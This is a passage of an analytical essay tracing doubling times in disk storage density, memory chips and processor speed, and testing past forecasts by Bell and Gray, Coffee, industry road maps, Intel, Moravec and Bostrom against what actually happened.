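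In March 2001 the physicist Robert White wrote that storage density was growing by over 100% a year, the highest rate in its history. Edward Grochowski and Halem also put growth at essentially 100%. The densities of actual drives give a slightly lower figure. According to Grochowski, who ran IBM's storage device programme, the best product held 1 billion bits per square inch in 1996 and 4 billion in 1998. Drives reached about 10 billion in 2000 and between 35 and 70 billion in 2002. The 2002 range comes from Grochowski and Halem's estimate that density had risen 35-million-fold since the RAMAC, which held either 1,000 or 2,000 bits per square inch. Density therefore grew by between 80 and 100% a year from 1996 to 2002, doubling every twelve to fourteen months.

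Part of this surge probably came from getting laboratory results into products sooner. IBM's laboratory record rose from 1 billion bits in 1990 to 11.6 billion in about 1998, only 36% a year. Products took six years to reach the first record but came close to the second within about two. Density could grow faster in products than in the laboratory only while this delay was shrinking.

Hebrew University's *Moore’s law is no law of nature*, course notes from 2003, calls the yearly doubling of density per dollar "an anomaly" and gives the historic rate as a doubling every two years. The notes list Thompson and Best's article as a source, and the article has stronger evidence for this view. Thompson and Best considered even 60% a year well above the average of the previous forty years. Density had risen about five-million-fold between 1956 and 2000, or 42% a year, which doubles it every two years.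 They expected growth to slow substantially as drives went from ten to a hundred times the density of 2000. Grochowski and Halem also thought the 100% annual rate would have to fall.

Earlier forecasts from inside the industry had been too cautious. In *Outlook for maintaining areal density growth in magnetic recording*, Grochowski and Thompson (1994) expected smooth progress to at least 5 billion bits per square inch by 2000, about half the density drives reached.

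### Capacity, price and memory chips

The capacity of a single drive grew much more slowly than density. The RAMAC held 5 megabytes and a large IBM drive of 2002 held 146 gigabytes, a 29,000-fold gain in 46 years. Capacity therefore doubled every 3.1 years, while density doubled every 1.8 years. Most of the difference is because the 2002 drive had fewer and smaller platters, 3.3 inches across compared with 24 inches in the RAMAC.

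If a drive's price and platter area stay the same, its price per megabyte falls in inverse proportion to density. Density growth of 60% a year cuts the price per megabyte by 37% a year, and growth of 100% cuts it by 50%. Grochowski and Halem found that disk prices had fallen at these two rates.

Butler and colleagues charted how much disk capacity physicists got for a million dollars, which doubled roughly every 1.3 years over three decades. Density grew more slowly, doubling about every 1.8 years over roughly the same period, so much of the gain must have come from cheaper drives. The physicists' methods included buying the cheapest, slowest consumer disks and putting a layer of faster ones in front of them.

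Prices quoted for individual years are unreliable. Grochowski put the average for 1998 at under $70 per gigabyte, White's figure for early 2001 works out at about $100, and the Hebrew University notes give $1 for April 2002. The notes use an online price comparison site, which would list the cheapest drives, but this can hardly explain a hundredfold difference from White's figure about a year earlier. White's figure is also hard to reconcile with the lower average for 1998.

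Between 1971 and 1991, memory chips improved faster than disks. DRAM capacity per chip doubled every 18 months, and transistor density doubled about every 26 months. *Disk Drive Science*, a history from the University of Southampton, argues that disks would have become a niche product if DRAM had overtaken them in density, and that IBM's new read heads prevented this. It dates the recovery of disks to the mid-1980s, but 1991 is more likely because IBM's own engineers give that year.

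DRAM prices fell about as fast as capacity per chip rose. The price of one bit fell from about 5 cents in 1971 to 0.00002 cents in 1999, halving every 1.6 years. At the 1999 price, a megabyte of DRAM cost about $1.70, more than twenty times the average price of a megabyte of disk in 1998.

A denser storage technology can still be more expensive. Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, overtook disks in density in 2014, with 1,200 billion bits per square inch against 900 billion, but two years later it still cost eight times as much per gigabyte. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn (2017) compiled these yearly industry figures at IBM for *Moore’s Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*.

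### Kryder's law and the slowdown

In August 2005 *Scientific American* published "Kryder's Law", named after Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. It reported that disk density had increased a thousandfold within fifteen years, from about 100 million bits per square inch around 1990 to 110 billion in 2005, a doubling every eighteen months. Growth had slowed by the time the article appeared. Fontana and colleagues put it at 39% a year between 2003 and 2011, a doubling every 2.1 years.

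Even this rate required a new recording method. Until the mid-2000s, drives magnetized the coating along the surface of the platter. Perpendicular recording magnetizes it at right angles to the surface, which allows a thicker coating and a stronger writing field, so the grains can be more stable. In 2000, Thompson and Best thought the delay from switching would be fatal to any company that tried. The industry did switch, and *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) shows drive capacity rising from 0.5 terabytes with the old method to 18 terabytes with perpendicular recording.

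In 2009, Kryder and Chang Soo Kim's *After Hard Drives: What Comes Next?* projected that storage density would keep growing about 40% a year, so that a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. But a 2.5-inch platter held about 0.3 terabytes in 2009 and only 0.6 in 2014, which is growth of 15% a year. Reaching 20 terabytes per platter by 2020 would have required growth of nearly 80% a year from 2014 on.

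Seagate's 2026 drives have roughly a tenth of the density that Kryder and Kim expected for 2020. They hold 4.4 terabytes per platter, and each platter has about twice the area of those in the forecast. The price forecast was further off. Kryder and Kim expected $1 per terabyte in 2020, but a 4-terabyte drive cost about $19 per terabyte in 2018 and an 8-terabyte drive cost $22 per terabyte in 2023.

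Some engineers predicted the slowdown. IT Jungle (2011) reported that IBM researchers expected drives to hold about 6 terabytes in 2014, although growth at the historical rate of 40% a year would have led to 12-terabyte drives. Seagate released a 6-terabyte drive in April 2014 and an 8-terabyte drive that August.

Density grew only 8% a year between 2011 and 2016, from 750 to 1,100 billion bits per square inch. Butler and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the bits on 4-terabyte drives were close to the limit of magnetic stability. They also pointed to a shrinking consumer market, as laptops moved to flash. Manufacturers responded by raising the number of platters in a drive from four to seven or eight. This largely accounted for the increase in capacity from 4 to 10 terabytes, but it also meant making more heads and disk surfaces.

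Price per gigabyte fell 21% a year from 2008 to 2016, while density growth of 14% a year would have cut it by only about 12% a year. Fontana and colleagues suggest that competition was one reason for the difference. The decline was not steady, and the price stayed at 10 cents from 2010 to 2012, a period in which floods in Thailand disrupted production.

### Heat-assisted recording and drives in 2026

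To make grains smaller without letting heat erase them, engineers need a coating whose magnetization is harder to change, such as an iron-platinum alloy. But an ordinary head's magnetic field is too weak to write on it. In heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), a laser in the head heats a tiny spot on the platter for less than a nanosecond. The heat makes the grains easier to magnetize, the head writes the bit, and the spot cools.

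Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) arrived much later than the industry had planned. A consortium's 2014 road map projected growth of 30% a year, to 10 trillion bits per square inch and 100-terabyte drives in 2025 (AIwire, *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25*, 2014). But Seagate did not introduce its first volume HAMR platform until 2024, according to Maruccia's *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB*. In *Future of Tape*, a March 2024 talk, IBM researcher Lantz described disk scaling as stagnant.

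Seagate's largest drive in 2026 holds 44 terabytes on ten platters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*. There are two rough ways to estimate its areal density. The Hebrew University notes give the usable area of a 3.5-inch platter as 52 square centimetres a side, which implies 2.2 trillion bits per square inch. This is probably too low, because drives also use space for error correction and for markings that guide the head. In 2017, Fontana and colleagues paired 1.4 terabytes per platter with a density of 1 trillion bits per square inch, and the same ratio gives 3.1 trillion for the new drive. These estimates imply that density has grown 7 to 11% a year since 2016.

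HAMR drives do not yet hold much more than drives that use the older method. Western Digital (2026) announced in February that customers were testing a 40-terabyte drive that uses an improved form of conventional recording. Seagate plans 50-terabyte drives for late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027*, which would be growth of about 8% a year. Seagate's road map still includes 100-terabyte drives. Trantham (2026), in slides from Seagate, lists three obstacles to higher density. Bringing the head closer to the platter requires smoother surfaces and a thinner lubricant, smaller grains lose magnetic strength, and smaller sensors pick up more noise.

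Storage has also stopped getting cheaper, at least for now. Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, reports that Seagate had revenue of $3.6 billion in the quarter to June 2026 and shipped 218 million terabytes, or about $16.50 per terabyte. Revenue rose 47% from a year earlier and capacity shipped rose 34%, so revenue per terabyte rose about 10%. Demand from data centres, much of it for AI, is so strong that Seagate has already allocated most of its high-capacity drive output well into 2028.

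### Doubling times since 1997

The table gives the growth of areal density by period. The rows up to 1991 use the Computer History Museum's figures, and the last row uses both estimates for 2026.

| Period | Annual growth | Doubling time | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 50% | 1.7 years | Early drives |
| 1971–1991 | about 25% | 3.1 years | Maturing technology |
| 1991–1996 | 60% | 1.5 years | Magnetoresistive heads, competition, smaller drives |
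| 1996–2002 | 80–100% | 1.0–1.2 years | Giant-magnetoresistive heads |
| 2003–2011 | 39% | 2.1 years | Perpendicular recording |
| 2011–2016 | 8% | 9 years | More platters per drive |
| 2016–2026 | 7–11% | 7–10 years | HAMR, from 2024 |

Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the 1 billion bits per square inch of 1996 and the 4 billion of 1998 gives 2 billion for 1997. From that starting point, density has risen between 1,100-fold and 1,550-fold in the 29 years to 2026, an average doubling time of 2.7 to 2.9 years. Starting from the 1996 or the 1998 product instead widens the range to between 2.6 and 3.1 years. If density had doubled every two years from 1997, drives in 2026 would hold 46 trillion bits per square inch, about fifteen to twenty times what they do.

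A forecast that started from 2 billion bits in 1997 would have been accurate for a while with any of the three common doubling times.

| Assumed doubling time | Last year it roughly matched | Forecast for 2026 (trillion bits per square inch) | Too high in 2026 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2002 | 1.1 million | 350,000–490,000 |
| 18 months | 2009 | 1,300 | 400–600 |
| 2 years | 2015 | 46 | 15–21 |

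The forecast based on density doubling every two years was too low for most of this period. It gave 90 billion bits per square inch for 2008, when drives already held 380 billion. It was almost exactly right for 2015 and has been too high since.

Capacity doubled and price halved somewhat faster on average, though both still took more than two years. The largest 3.5-inch drive went from 18 gigabytes in 1998 to 44 terabytes in 2026, doubling every 2.5 years, partly because of the extra platters. Price per gigabyte, not adjusted for inflation, fell from just under $70 to about 1.65 cents, halving every 2.3 years. The price figure is less certain because it compares an average drive price with one company's revenue per gigabyte.

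## What rates did computer-industry forecasters assume?

Forecasters inside the computer industry usually expected the capacity of memory chips to double every eighteen months. They mostly assumed that speed would double every eighteen months to about two years, but their doubling times for clock rates ranged from a little over two years to more than seven. The main forecasts below come from two Microsoft researchers, a technology journalist and the planners of the US semiconductor industry. The planners' targets for memory chips were far too high, and several forecasts of processor speed over the next ten to fifteen years were too low.

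### Bell and Gray's forecast for 2047

In a 1997 chapter with forecasts to 2047, Bell and Gray put growth in processor speed, storage capacity and transmission rate at 60% a year, or about a hundredfold each decade. They calculated that if this rate held, the gain by 2047 would be 10 billion-fold. (Compounding exactly 60% gives 16 billion.) They also gave a figure they considered safe, a gain of 100,000-fold.

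The 60% rate matches the growth of memory chips from 1 kilobit in 1972 to 64 megabits in 1996. According to Elon University's *1-gigbit chips could be in use by 2002*, Bell had already relied on this pattern in 1992, when he expected gigabit chips by 2002 because memory had quadrupled every three years.

The evidence for transmission was weaker. Ethernet, the standard for local networks, carried 10 million bits a second in the early 1980s and 1 billion in 1997. That hundredfold gain in about fifteen years is a doubling every 2.3 years, and Bell and Gray themselves estimated a doubling every three.

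Because packaging and distribution have fixed costs, they also used a lower rate for the price of complete computers, which they expected to fall by about 20% a year, halving every three years. In 1975 Bell had used the same rate to forecast that a time-shared system costing $1 million would sell for $8,000 in 1997, and by his own account he was right.

A footnote explains the safe figure. It assumes that the number of transistors per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 a year for thirteen years, until 2010, when the industry's 1994 road map ended:

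1.6^13 ≈ 450

To reach 100,000, computers would need a further gain of about 225 in the remaining 37 years:

225^(1/37) ≈ 1.16

The doubling time is therefore eighteen months until 2010 and 4.7 years after that, averaging three years over the whole period. Bell and Gray calculated the 16% annual growth rate after 2010 by working backwards from a 100,000-fold increase. They meant it to show how little growth that increase required, not to estimate actual growth. They also treated a gain in transistors as an equal gain in computing power.

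Bell and Gray wrote that "if current trends continue", computers could match the human brain by 2047. They took the brain's capacity to be one petaop (a thousand trillion operations a second) and 10 terabytes of memory. But growth of 60% a year would reach both figures much sooner. The chapter describes two machines that can serve as starting points for this calculation. One is a 1994 Sun computer, of the kind that rendered the film *Toy Story*, whose processor ran 165 million instructions a second. The other is a machine that the 1994 road map implied for 2010, with 30 gigabytes of memory and a speed of 15 billion instructions a second.

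| Goal | Starting point | Date at 60% a year | Bell and Gray's date | Doubling time their date implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion operations a second | Sun, 1994 | 2022 | about 2030 | 1.9 years |
| One petaop | Sun, 1994 | 2027 | 2047 | 2.4 years |
| One petaop | Road-map machine, 2010 | 2034 | 2047 | 2.3 years |
| 10 terabytes of main memory | Road-map machine, 2010 | 2022 | 2047 | 4.4 years |

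The first row is Bell and Gray's estimate of the speed needed to render *Toy Story* in real time. Each frame had taken a Sun computer seven hours, and a film shows 24 frames a second, so the new computer had to be about 605,000 times as fast. They expected better algorithms to contribute as much as better hardware, which would halve the wait and bring the date forward to about 2010.

The 2047 date implies that speed grows about 35% a year, while the memory date implies 17%, close to the 16% in the footnote. Bell and Gray probably did not calculate the date, since 2047 was the end of the period they were writing about, and "by 2047" allows for an earlier arrival. They also imagined a computer that people would wear, which would have to be smaller and cheaper than a workstation. If speed grew 60% a year from that of the 1994 Sun, a computer in 2047 would run at more than 10,000 petaops.

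Growth of 60% a year would have produced an 830,000-fold gain by 2026, compared with about 4,800-fold for the slower path in the footnote. The measured gains below use the rates and records from the previous two sections.

| Measure | Gain from 1997 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer | about 1.5 million |
| Computing per dollar, best-suited hardware | about 120,000 |
| Areal density of disks | 1,100–1,550 |
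| Microprocessor speed, SPEC programs | about 160 |

Only supercomputers have kept up with 60% annual growth, and they also grew in size and cost. Computing per dollar has already passed the gain that Bell and Gray thought safe for fifty years, but it would have to grow by about 70% a year from now to reach 10 billion by 2047. Disks and single processors have fallen behind even the footnote's path. Disk density would have to grow by about 23% a year, more than twice its recent rate, to reach 100,000 by 2047.

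Hardware reached both brain-sized targets early. The fastest supercomputer passed one petaop (a thousand trillion operations a second) in 2008, and a single Nvidia H100 chip, released in 2022, runs at about that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Disk drives reached 10 terabytes by 2016. The chip's release is close to the 2027 date implied by 60% annual growth, although 16-bit arithmetic is easier to speed up than the general instructions that MIPS measures.

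### Coffee's forecast from two chips

Peter Coffee, a technology journalist, made a ten-year forecast in a 1995 talk and reviewed it eleven years later in *Dont Sell Tech Growth Short* (Coffee, 2006). He drew his trend through two Intel processors:

- a 16 MHz 386, which cost $390 in 1988
- a 66 MHz 486, which cost $501 in 1993 and was about 7.8 times as fast

From these, Coffee calculated that speed was growing by 45% a year and price by 5%. He projected a processor for 2005 that would run at 870 MHz, cost $790 and be 42 times as fast as the 486. About a third of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) would come from doing three times as much work per clock cycle. He told his audience that the projection was a bit daring, because many people thought Intel's x86 designs were too complicated for clock rates to keep rising so quickly.

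His growth rate doesn't quite fit his dates. A 7.8-fold gain in five years is 51% a year, while 45% a year takes about 5.5 years to produce it. Coffee must have used the longer interval, perhaps because he knew the months in which the chips went on sale. It also reproduces his other figures:

- Speed: 7.8^(10/5.5) ≈ 42
- Clock rate: 66 × (66/16)^(10/5.5) ≈ 870 MHz
- Price: 501 × (501/390)^(10/5.5) ≈ $790

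If the interval had been exactly five years, he would have projected a 61-fold gain in speed. A six-month difference between two data points therefore changed the ten-year forecast by almost half.

Coffee projected that computer speed would double every 1.9 years. Price-performance would grow more slowly because the price was rising too. Dividing the annual growth factor for speed (1.45) by that for price (1.05) gives growth of 38% a year, which doubles price-performance in about 2.1 years. Coffee thus got a doubling time of roughly two years from his own data, without using Moore's law.

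In 2006 he could buy a 2 GHz Intel Core Duo for $320. He estimated that each of its two cores did 60% more work per cycle than the 486, and concluded that price-performance was "almost 12 times better" than he had forecast. His own figures give a smaller margin:

- Speed relative to the 486: (2,000 / 66) × 1.6 × 2 cores ≈ 97
- Speed relative to the forecast: 97 / 42 ≈ 2.3
- Price relative to the forecast: 790 / 320 ≈ 2.5 times cheaper
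- Price-performance relative to the forecast: 2.3 × 2.5 ≈ 5.7

Coffee instead calculated that the new chip did about seven times as much work as he had forecast. He seems to have multiplied the clock ratio of 2.3 by two cores and by 1.6. But the 1.6 compares a core with the 486, and his forecast had already allowed for three times the 486's work per cycle. He may then have treated a 60% lower price as another factor of 1.6, which would give 11.8. A 60% price cut multiplies the work per dollar by 2.5.

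Much of the remaining error comes from dates. Coffee used the 1993 chip as his starting point for 1995, and he compared his forecast for 2005 with a chip bought in 2006. Together these gaps add up to three years, or a factor of about 2.7 at his own growth rate. The other factor of 2.1 comes from his rate being too low. Price-performance improved about 150-fold between the 486 and the Core Duo. It doubled every 1.5 years counting from 1995, as he did in his talk, but every 1.8 years counting from 1993, when the 486 had the price he quoted. For a program that can use only one core, the doubling time from 1993 is 2.1 years, the same as he had assumed.

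These results depend on his estimate of work per cycle, which looks low. By that estimate, one core of the Core Duo is 48 times as fast as the 486, whereas the fastest microprocessors in the SPEC record improved about 120-fold from 1993 to 2006. If the Core Duo improved on the 486 by that much, his forecast was further off than calculated here.

The starting date explains even more of his other error, which was about connection speed. Coffee compared a 1987 modem, which ran at 1,200 bits a second, with a 1992 modem, which ran at 9,600. He projected 610,000 bits a second for 2005, but his trend reaches that speed after ten years, in 2002. The same trend gives 2.1 million for 2005 and 3.2 million for 2006. His actual connection in 2006 ran at about 2.4 million, four times his projection but slightly below his trend.

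### The semiconductor road maps

The US chip industry's trade body published national road maps in 1992, 1994 and 1997, each looking fifteen years ahead, according to their international successor, ITRS (2001). The national road maps set out what chipmakers and their suppliers would need to achieve in each manufacturing generation.

Successive plans assumed the usual fourfold increase in memory capacity every three years. A table in the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* runs from 16 megabits in 1992 to 16 gigabits in 2007. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) gives a later version, from 64 megabits in 1995 to 64 gigabits in 2010. Both plans project a thousandfold gain in fifteen years, or a doubling every eighteen months.

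The 1994 targets for 2010 were too high for memory and too low for speed. The largest ordinary DRAM chips in production in 2010 held about 4 gigabits, a sixteenth of the target. Bell and Gray took a speed of 15 billion instructions a second from the road map. If the 165-MIPS Sun processor had improved at the SPEC rates from 1994, it would have reached about 30 billion by 2010, on a single core.

By 1997 the leading companies were introducing new generations about every two years. Products with 250-nanometre features were shipping a year ahead of the 1994 plan, and planners had brought the 180-nanometre generation forward from 2001 to 1999. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) says features shrank by 15.5% a year between 1995 and 1999, up from a long-run 10.5%. At the higher rate, smaller features alone double density every 2.1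 years instead of every 3.1. The association expected the three-year cycle to return after 2003 because it was not clear what would replace existing methods of printing circuits.

Its targets for 2012 imply quite different doubling times for different quantities. The last column gives typical or leading products of that year.

| Quantity | 1997 | Target for 2012 | Implied doubling time | Shipped in 2012 |
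|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM chip, first samples | 256 megabits | 256 gigabits | 1.5 years | about 4 gigabits |
| DRAM chip, volume production | 64 megabits | 64 gigabits | 1.5 years | about 4 gigabits |
| Transistors per microprocessor | 11 million | 1.4 billion | 2.1 years | 1.4 billion (Intel's Ivy Bridge) |
| Fastest clock within part of a chip | 750 MHz | 10,000 MHz | 4.0 years | 4,000–6,000 MHz |
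| Fastest clock across a whole chip | 750 MHz | 3,000 MHz | 7.5 years | no close equivalent |
| Clock across a mass-market chip | 400 MHz | 1,800 MHz | 6.9 years | 3,000–4,000 MHz |

The road map also called for the cost of a bit of DRAM to fall by 29% a year, which halves it every two years. A forecaster could therefore have found support in it for a period of eighteen months, two years or four years.

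The association wrote that these figures had to be "realistic but aggressive", because leading companies used them as targets to beat, and that many would be obsolete within two or three years. William Spencer, who presented the earlier table, was just as cautious, and his last prediction was that all his earlier ones were wrong. He expected the silicon transistor to meet no physical barrier before 2010, but he warned that the industry could stall in that decade because companies had cut back the research laboratories behind most of its past advances.

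### Why the memory and clock targets failed

The plan for DRAM depended on both denser and much larger chips. Density was to rise 177-fold between 1997 and 2012, doubling every two years, while the area of a newly introduced chip grew from 280 to 1,580 square millimetres. The increase in area shortened the doubling time for capacity from two years to eighteen months. The 2012 chip would be about four centimetres on a side and would exceed the 1,300 square millimetres that the same road map expected a lithography machine to print in one exposure.

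Even the density target of 17 billion bits per square centimetre was unrealistic with the planned line widths. An ordinary DRAM cell stores one bit where two lines cross. Lines 50 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width repeat every 100 nanometres, so two sets of them cross at most 10 billion times in a square centimetre. To reach the target, manufacturers would have had to use finer lines, stack the cells or store more than one bit in each.

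Two years later, in 1999, the industry lowered its targets. The new schedule, as reported by the trade site Design & Reuse, projected that DRAM chips would grow from 2 gigabits in 2001 to 104 gigabits in 2014, doubling every 2.3 years. This implies about 60 gigabits in 2012, down from 256 in the earlier schedule but still about fifteen times too high. The capacity of chips in volume production actually doubled about every 2.5 years between 1997 and 2012.

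The clock targets were lower than the trend at the time implied, with PC clock rates doubling every two and a half years. PC processors reached 3 GHz in 2002, when the road map's target for the fastest local clock was about 1.8 GHz. Clock rates then stalled, and the target rose above the speed of the fastest chips between 2006 and 2009. The 10 GHz target was based on supply voltage falling from 1.8–2.5 volts to 0.5–0.6 volts. That would cut the energy of each switching operation by a factor of about 13 to 17, but designers could not lower the voltage that far.

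The 1999 road map, by contrast, underestimated the growth in clock speed. Tech Monitor reported that it forecast 3.6 GHz microprocessors for 2014. The fastest x86 chips in 1999 ran at a little over 700 MHz, so the forecast assumed a doubling every 6.4 years. Processors passed 3.6 GHz by 2005.

Forecasters who used the road maps could also introduce errors. *Computer Technology Forecast, 1997* gives the clock target for 2012 as 13,000 MHz, but the association's table has 10,000 MHz. It then compares the 13,000 MHz figure with the 266 MHz of a then-current PC, which suggests a 49-fold gain and a doubling time of 2.7 years. The road map started from a 750 MHz high-performance chip, so its 10,000 MHz target was only a 13-fold gain.

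### Forecasts from Intel

Intel's managers made similar forecasts, and an early one greatly underestimated speed. Yu (1996), who ran Intel's microprocessor business, compared predictions from 1989 with the chips of 1996. Intel had predicted 8 million transistors and 100 MIPS, but the chips had 6 million transistors and ran at 400 MIPS. The first 486 ran at 20 MIPS in 1989, so the forecast assumed that speed would double every three years, but it actually doubled every 1.6 years.

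Yu predicted 20,000 MIPS and a 4 GHz clock for 2006, with speed doubling every 1.8 years and clock rate every 2.3 years. This was a good forecast, since the fastest clocks ran at about 4 GHz by then, and applying the SPEC growth rates to the 400 MIPS of 1996 gives 14,000 MIPS for one core.

Yu's next forecast was less accurate. AFCEA reported that when Pentium II processors ran at 450 MHz, he expected processors to reach 10 GHz and 100 billion instructions a second by 2011. By the same SPEC-based estimate, a single core would have reached about 39 billion instructions a second by then, so only a chip with several cores could have reached 100 billion, and no mass-market processor came close to 10 GHz.

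In April 2002, Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, forecast that processors would reach 30 GHz by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. Processors ran at 3 GHz in 2002, so he was assuming that clock speed would double every 2.4 years, almost exactly the rate of the previous seventeen years. The trend ended within about three years, and his forecast was too high by a factor of at least five.

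## What rates did forecasts of human-level machine intelligence assume?

The best-known forecasts of human-level machine intelligence from this period assumed doubling times between nine months and two years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Bostrom assumed twelve to eighteen months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed nine months and later twelve, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager writing about artificial intelligence, assumed two years. Supercomputers reached the speeds that Moravec and Bostrom thought necessary on time or early. Cheap machines have met Moravec's target only if graphics processors count, and they fell far short of Kurzweil's.

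All four used roughly the same calculation. The forecaster estimates the brain's speed B in operations per second, takes a current machine of speed S and chooses a doubling time T. The machine has to double log₂(B/S) times, so

date = starting year + T × log₂(B/S)

A tenfold error in B or S moves the date by 3.3 doubling times. The result is a date for human-equivalent hardware, not for when anyone will know how to program it.

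### Estimates of the brain's speed

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. He reasoned in three steps:

- The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections.
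- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. The ratio of sizes is also imprecise. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A retina of a full square centimetre would have 1/30,000 the volume of the 1,500-cubic-centimetre brain he assumes, so his ratio of 100,000 implies an area of about a third of a square centimetre.

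In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up from the retina to the brain by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later account of his forecasts, that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by those counts would have given 10^12, a hundredth of his new estimate.

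Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and the same reasoning would imply a brain ten times slower than his estimate if the fraction were a third, or ten times faster if it were 1/300.

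Other forecasters counted synapses, the connections between neurons. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, used 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second, which gives 2 × 10^16.

These calculations treat every signal as useful computation. Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. He therefore used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower estimate. He argued that the cortex is probably at least as redundant as the retina, because evolution has had a better chance to optimize a simple task like the retina's edge detection. That is reasonable, but it leaves a thousandfold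 range, or ten doublings.

A more detailed simulation needs more speed. In a 2005 postscript Bostrom described Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM that aimed to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time on a machine running at 22.8 trillion operations a second. He put a whole brain at that level of detail at about 2 × 10^19. (Scaling by his own count of 10^11 neurons would give ten times as much.)

The table compares these estimates with the fastest computers on the TOP500 list.

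| Estimate | Operations per second | First supercomputer to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| Bostrom, every neuron | 10^17 | Summit, 2018 |
| Bostrom, Blue Brain detail | 2 × 10^19 | none by June 2026 |

For memory, Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. With his speed estimate, this gives one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio computers had kept since the 1940s. He took the match as support for both numbers, though one byte per synapse was a guess. Bostrom expected the speed requirement to be harder to meet than the memory requirement, and he did not use memory to estimate his dates.

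### Moravec's forecasts

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to reach 10^13 operations a second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to match it by 2030. That 10,000-fold drop in price requires about 13.3 doublings of speed per dollar, or one every eighteen months if they are spread over the twenty years between those dates.

The supercomputer arrived earlier than forecast. In November 2003, Virginia Tech's System X, a cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers, reached 10.3 trillion operations a second at a cost of about $5 million.

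Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold for the 1998 paper, but he still expected a $1,000 machine to match it in about 2030. The increase required another 3.3 doublings, which didn't delay the date because his newer data showed the price of computing falling faster than before. He thought the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and would be more than fast enough a decade later. But he did not expect anybody to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when there were already millions of people. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

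Moravec wrote that computer performance seemed to be doubling every twelve months, but his forecast of a date between 2020 and 2030 implies a doubling time of roughly fourteen to twenty months. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his next book, Moravec (1998) puts a 1997 personal computer at just over 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS requires a millionfold gain, or twenty doublings, which would take until 2017 at one doubling a year. Those computers cost a few thousand dollars, so meeting the $1,000 criterion would take another year or two.

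Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as a computer. Moravec measured speed in general-purpose instructions, and by that standard personal computers are far short of his forecast. Extending the growth rates for the SPEC programs to 2026 gives about 95,000 MIPS for one processor core. Sixteen cores together would reach 1.5 million MIPS, or 1.5% of his target.

The result is different for graphics processors. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080, which went on sale for $699 in 2020, has a peak speed of 119 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. That is above 10^14 in the first year of Moravec's decade. In 32-bit arithmetic the same card reaches only 30 trillion. By 2025, however, his $1,000 was equivalent to nearly $2,000 after inflation, and Nvidia's RTX 5090, sold at about that price, reached about 105 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic.

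One reason to count these cards is that Moravec based his estimate on image processing, which they do well. But he wanted a machine that could run any program at this speed, and the price of a card doesn't include the rest of the computer. Memory is a bigger problem, because the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of the 100 terabytes he thought a brain needed. Disk space for 100 terabytes cost about $1,650 at Seagate's average revenue per terabyte in 2026, but Moravec's ratio assumes that a machine can run through its whole memory in about a second, and disks are far too slow for that.

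His economic argument also assumed that each machine would replace one person. Companies now run large AI systems in data centres, where each machine serves many users and can cost far more than $1,000.

### Bostrom's forecast

Bostrom started from a 1997 supercomputer that performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second and gave a range of dates for each of his two estimates of the brain's computing power. The middle columns below show the dates calculated by putting his numbers into the formula.

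| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | At 12 months | At 18 months | Bostrom's dates | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | early 2004 | early 2007 | 2004–2008 | June 2005 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015–2024 | June 2018 |

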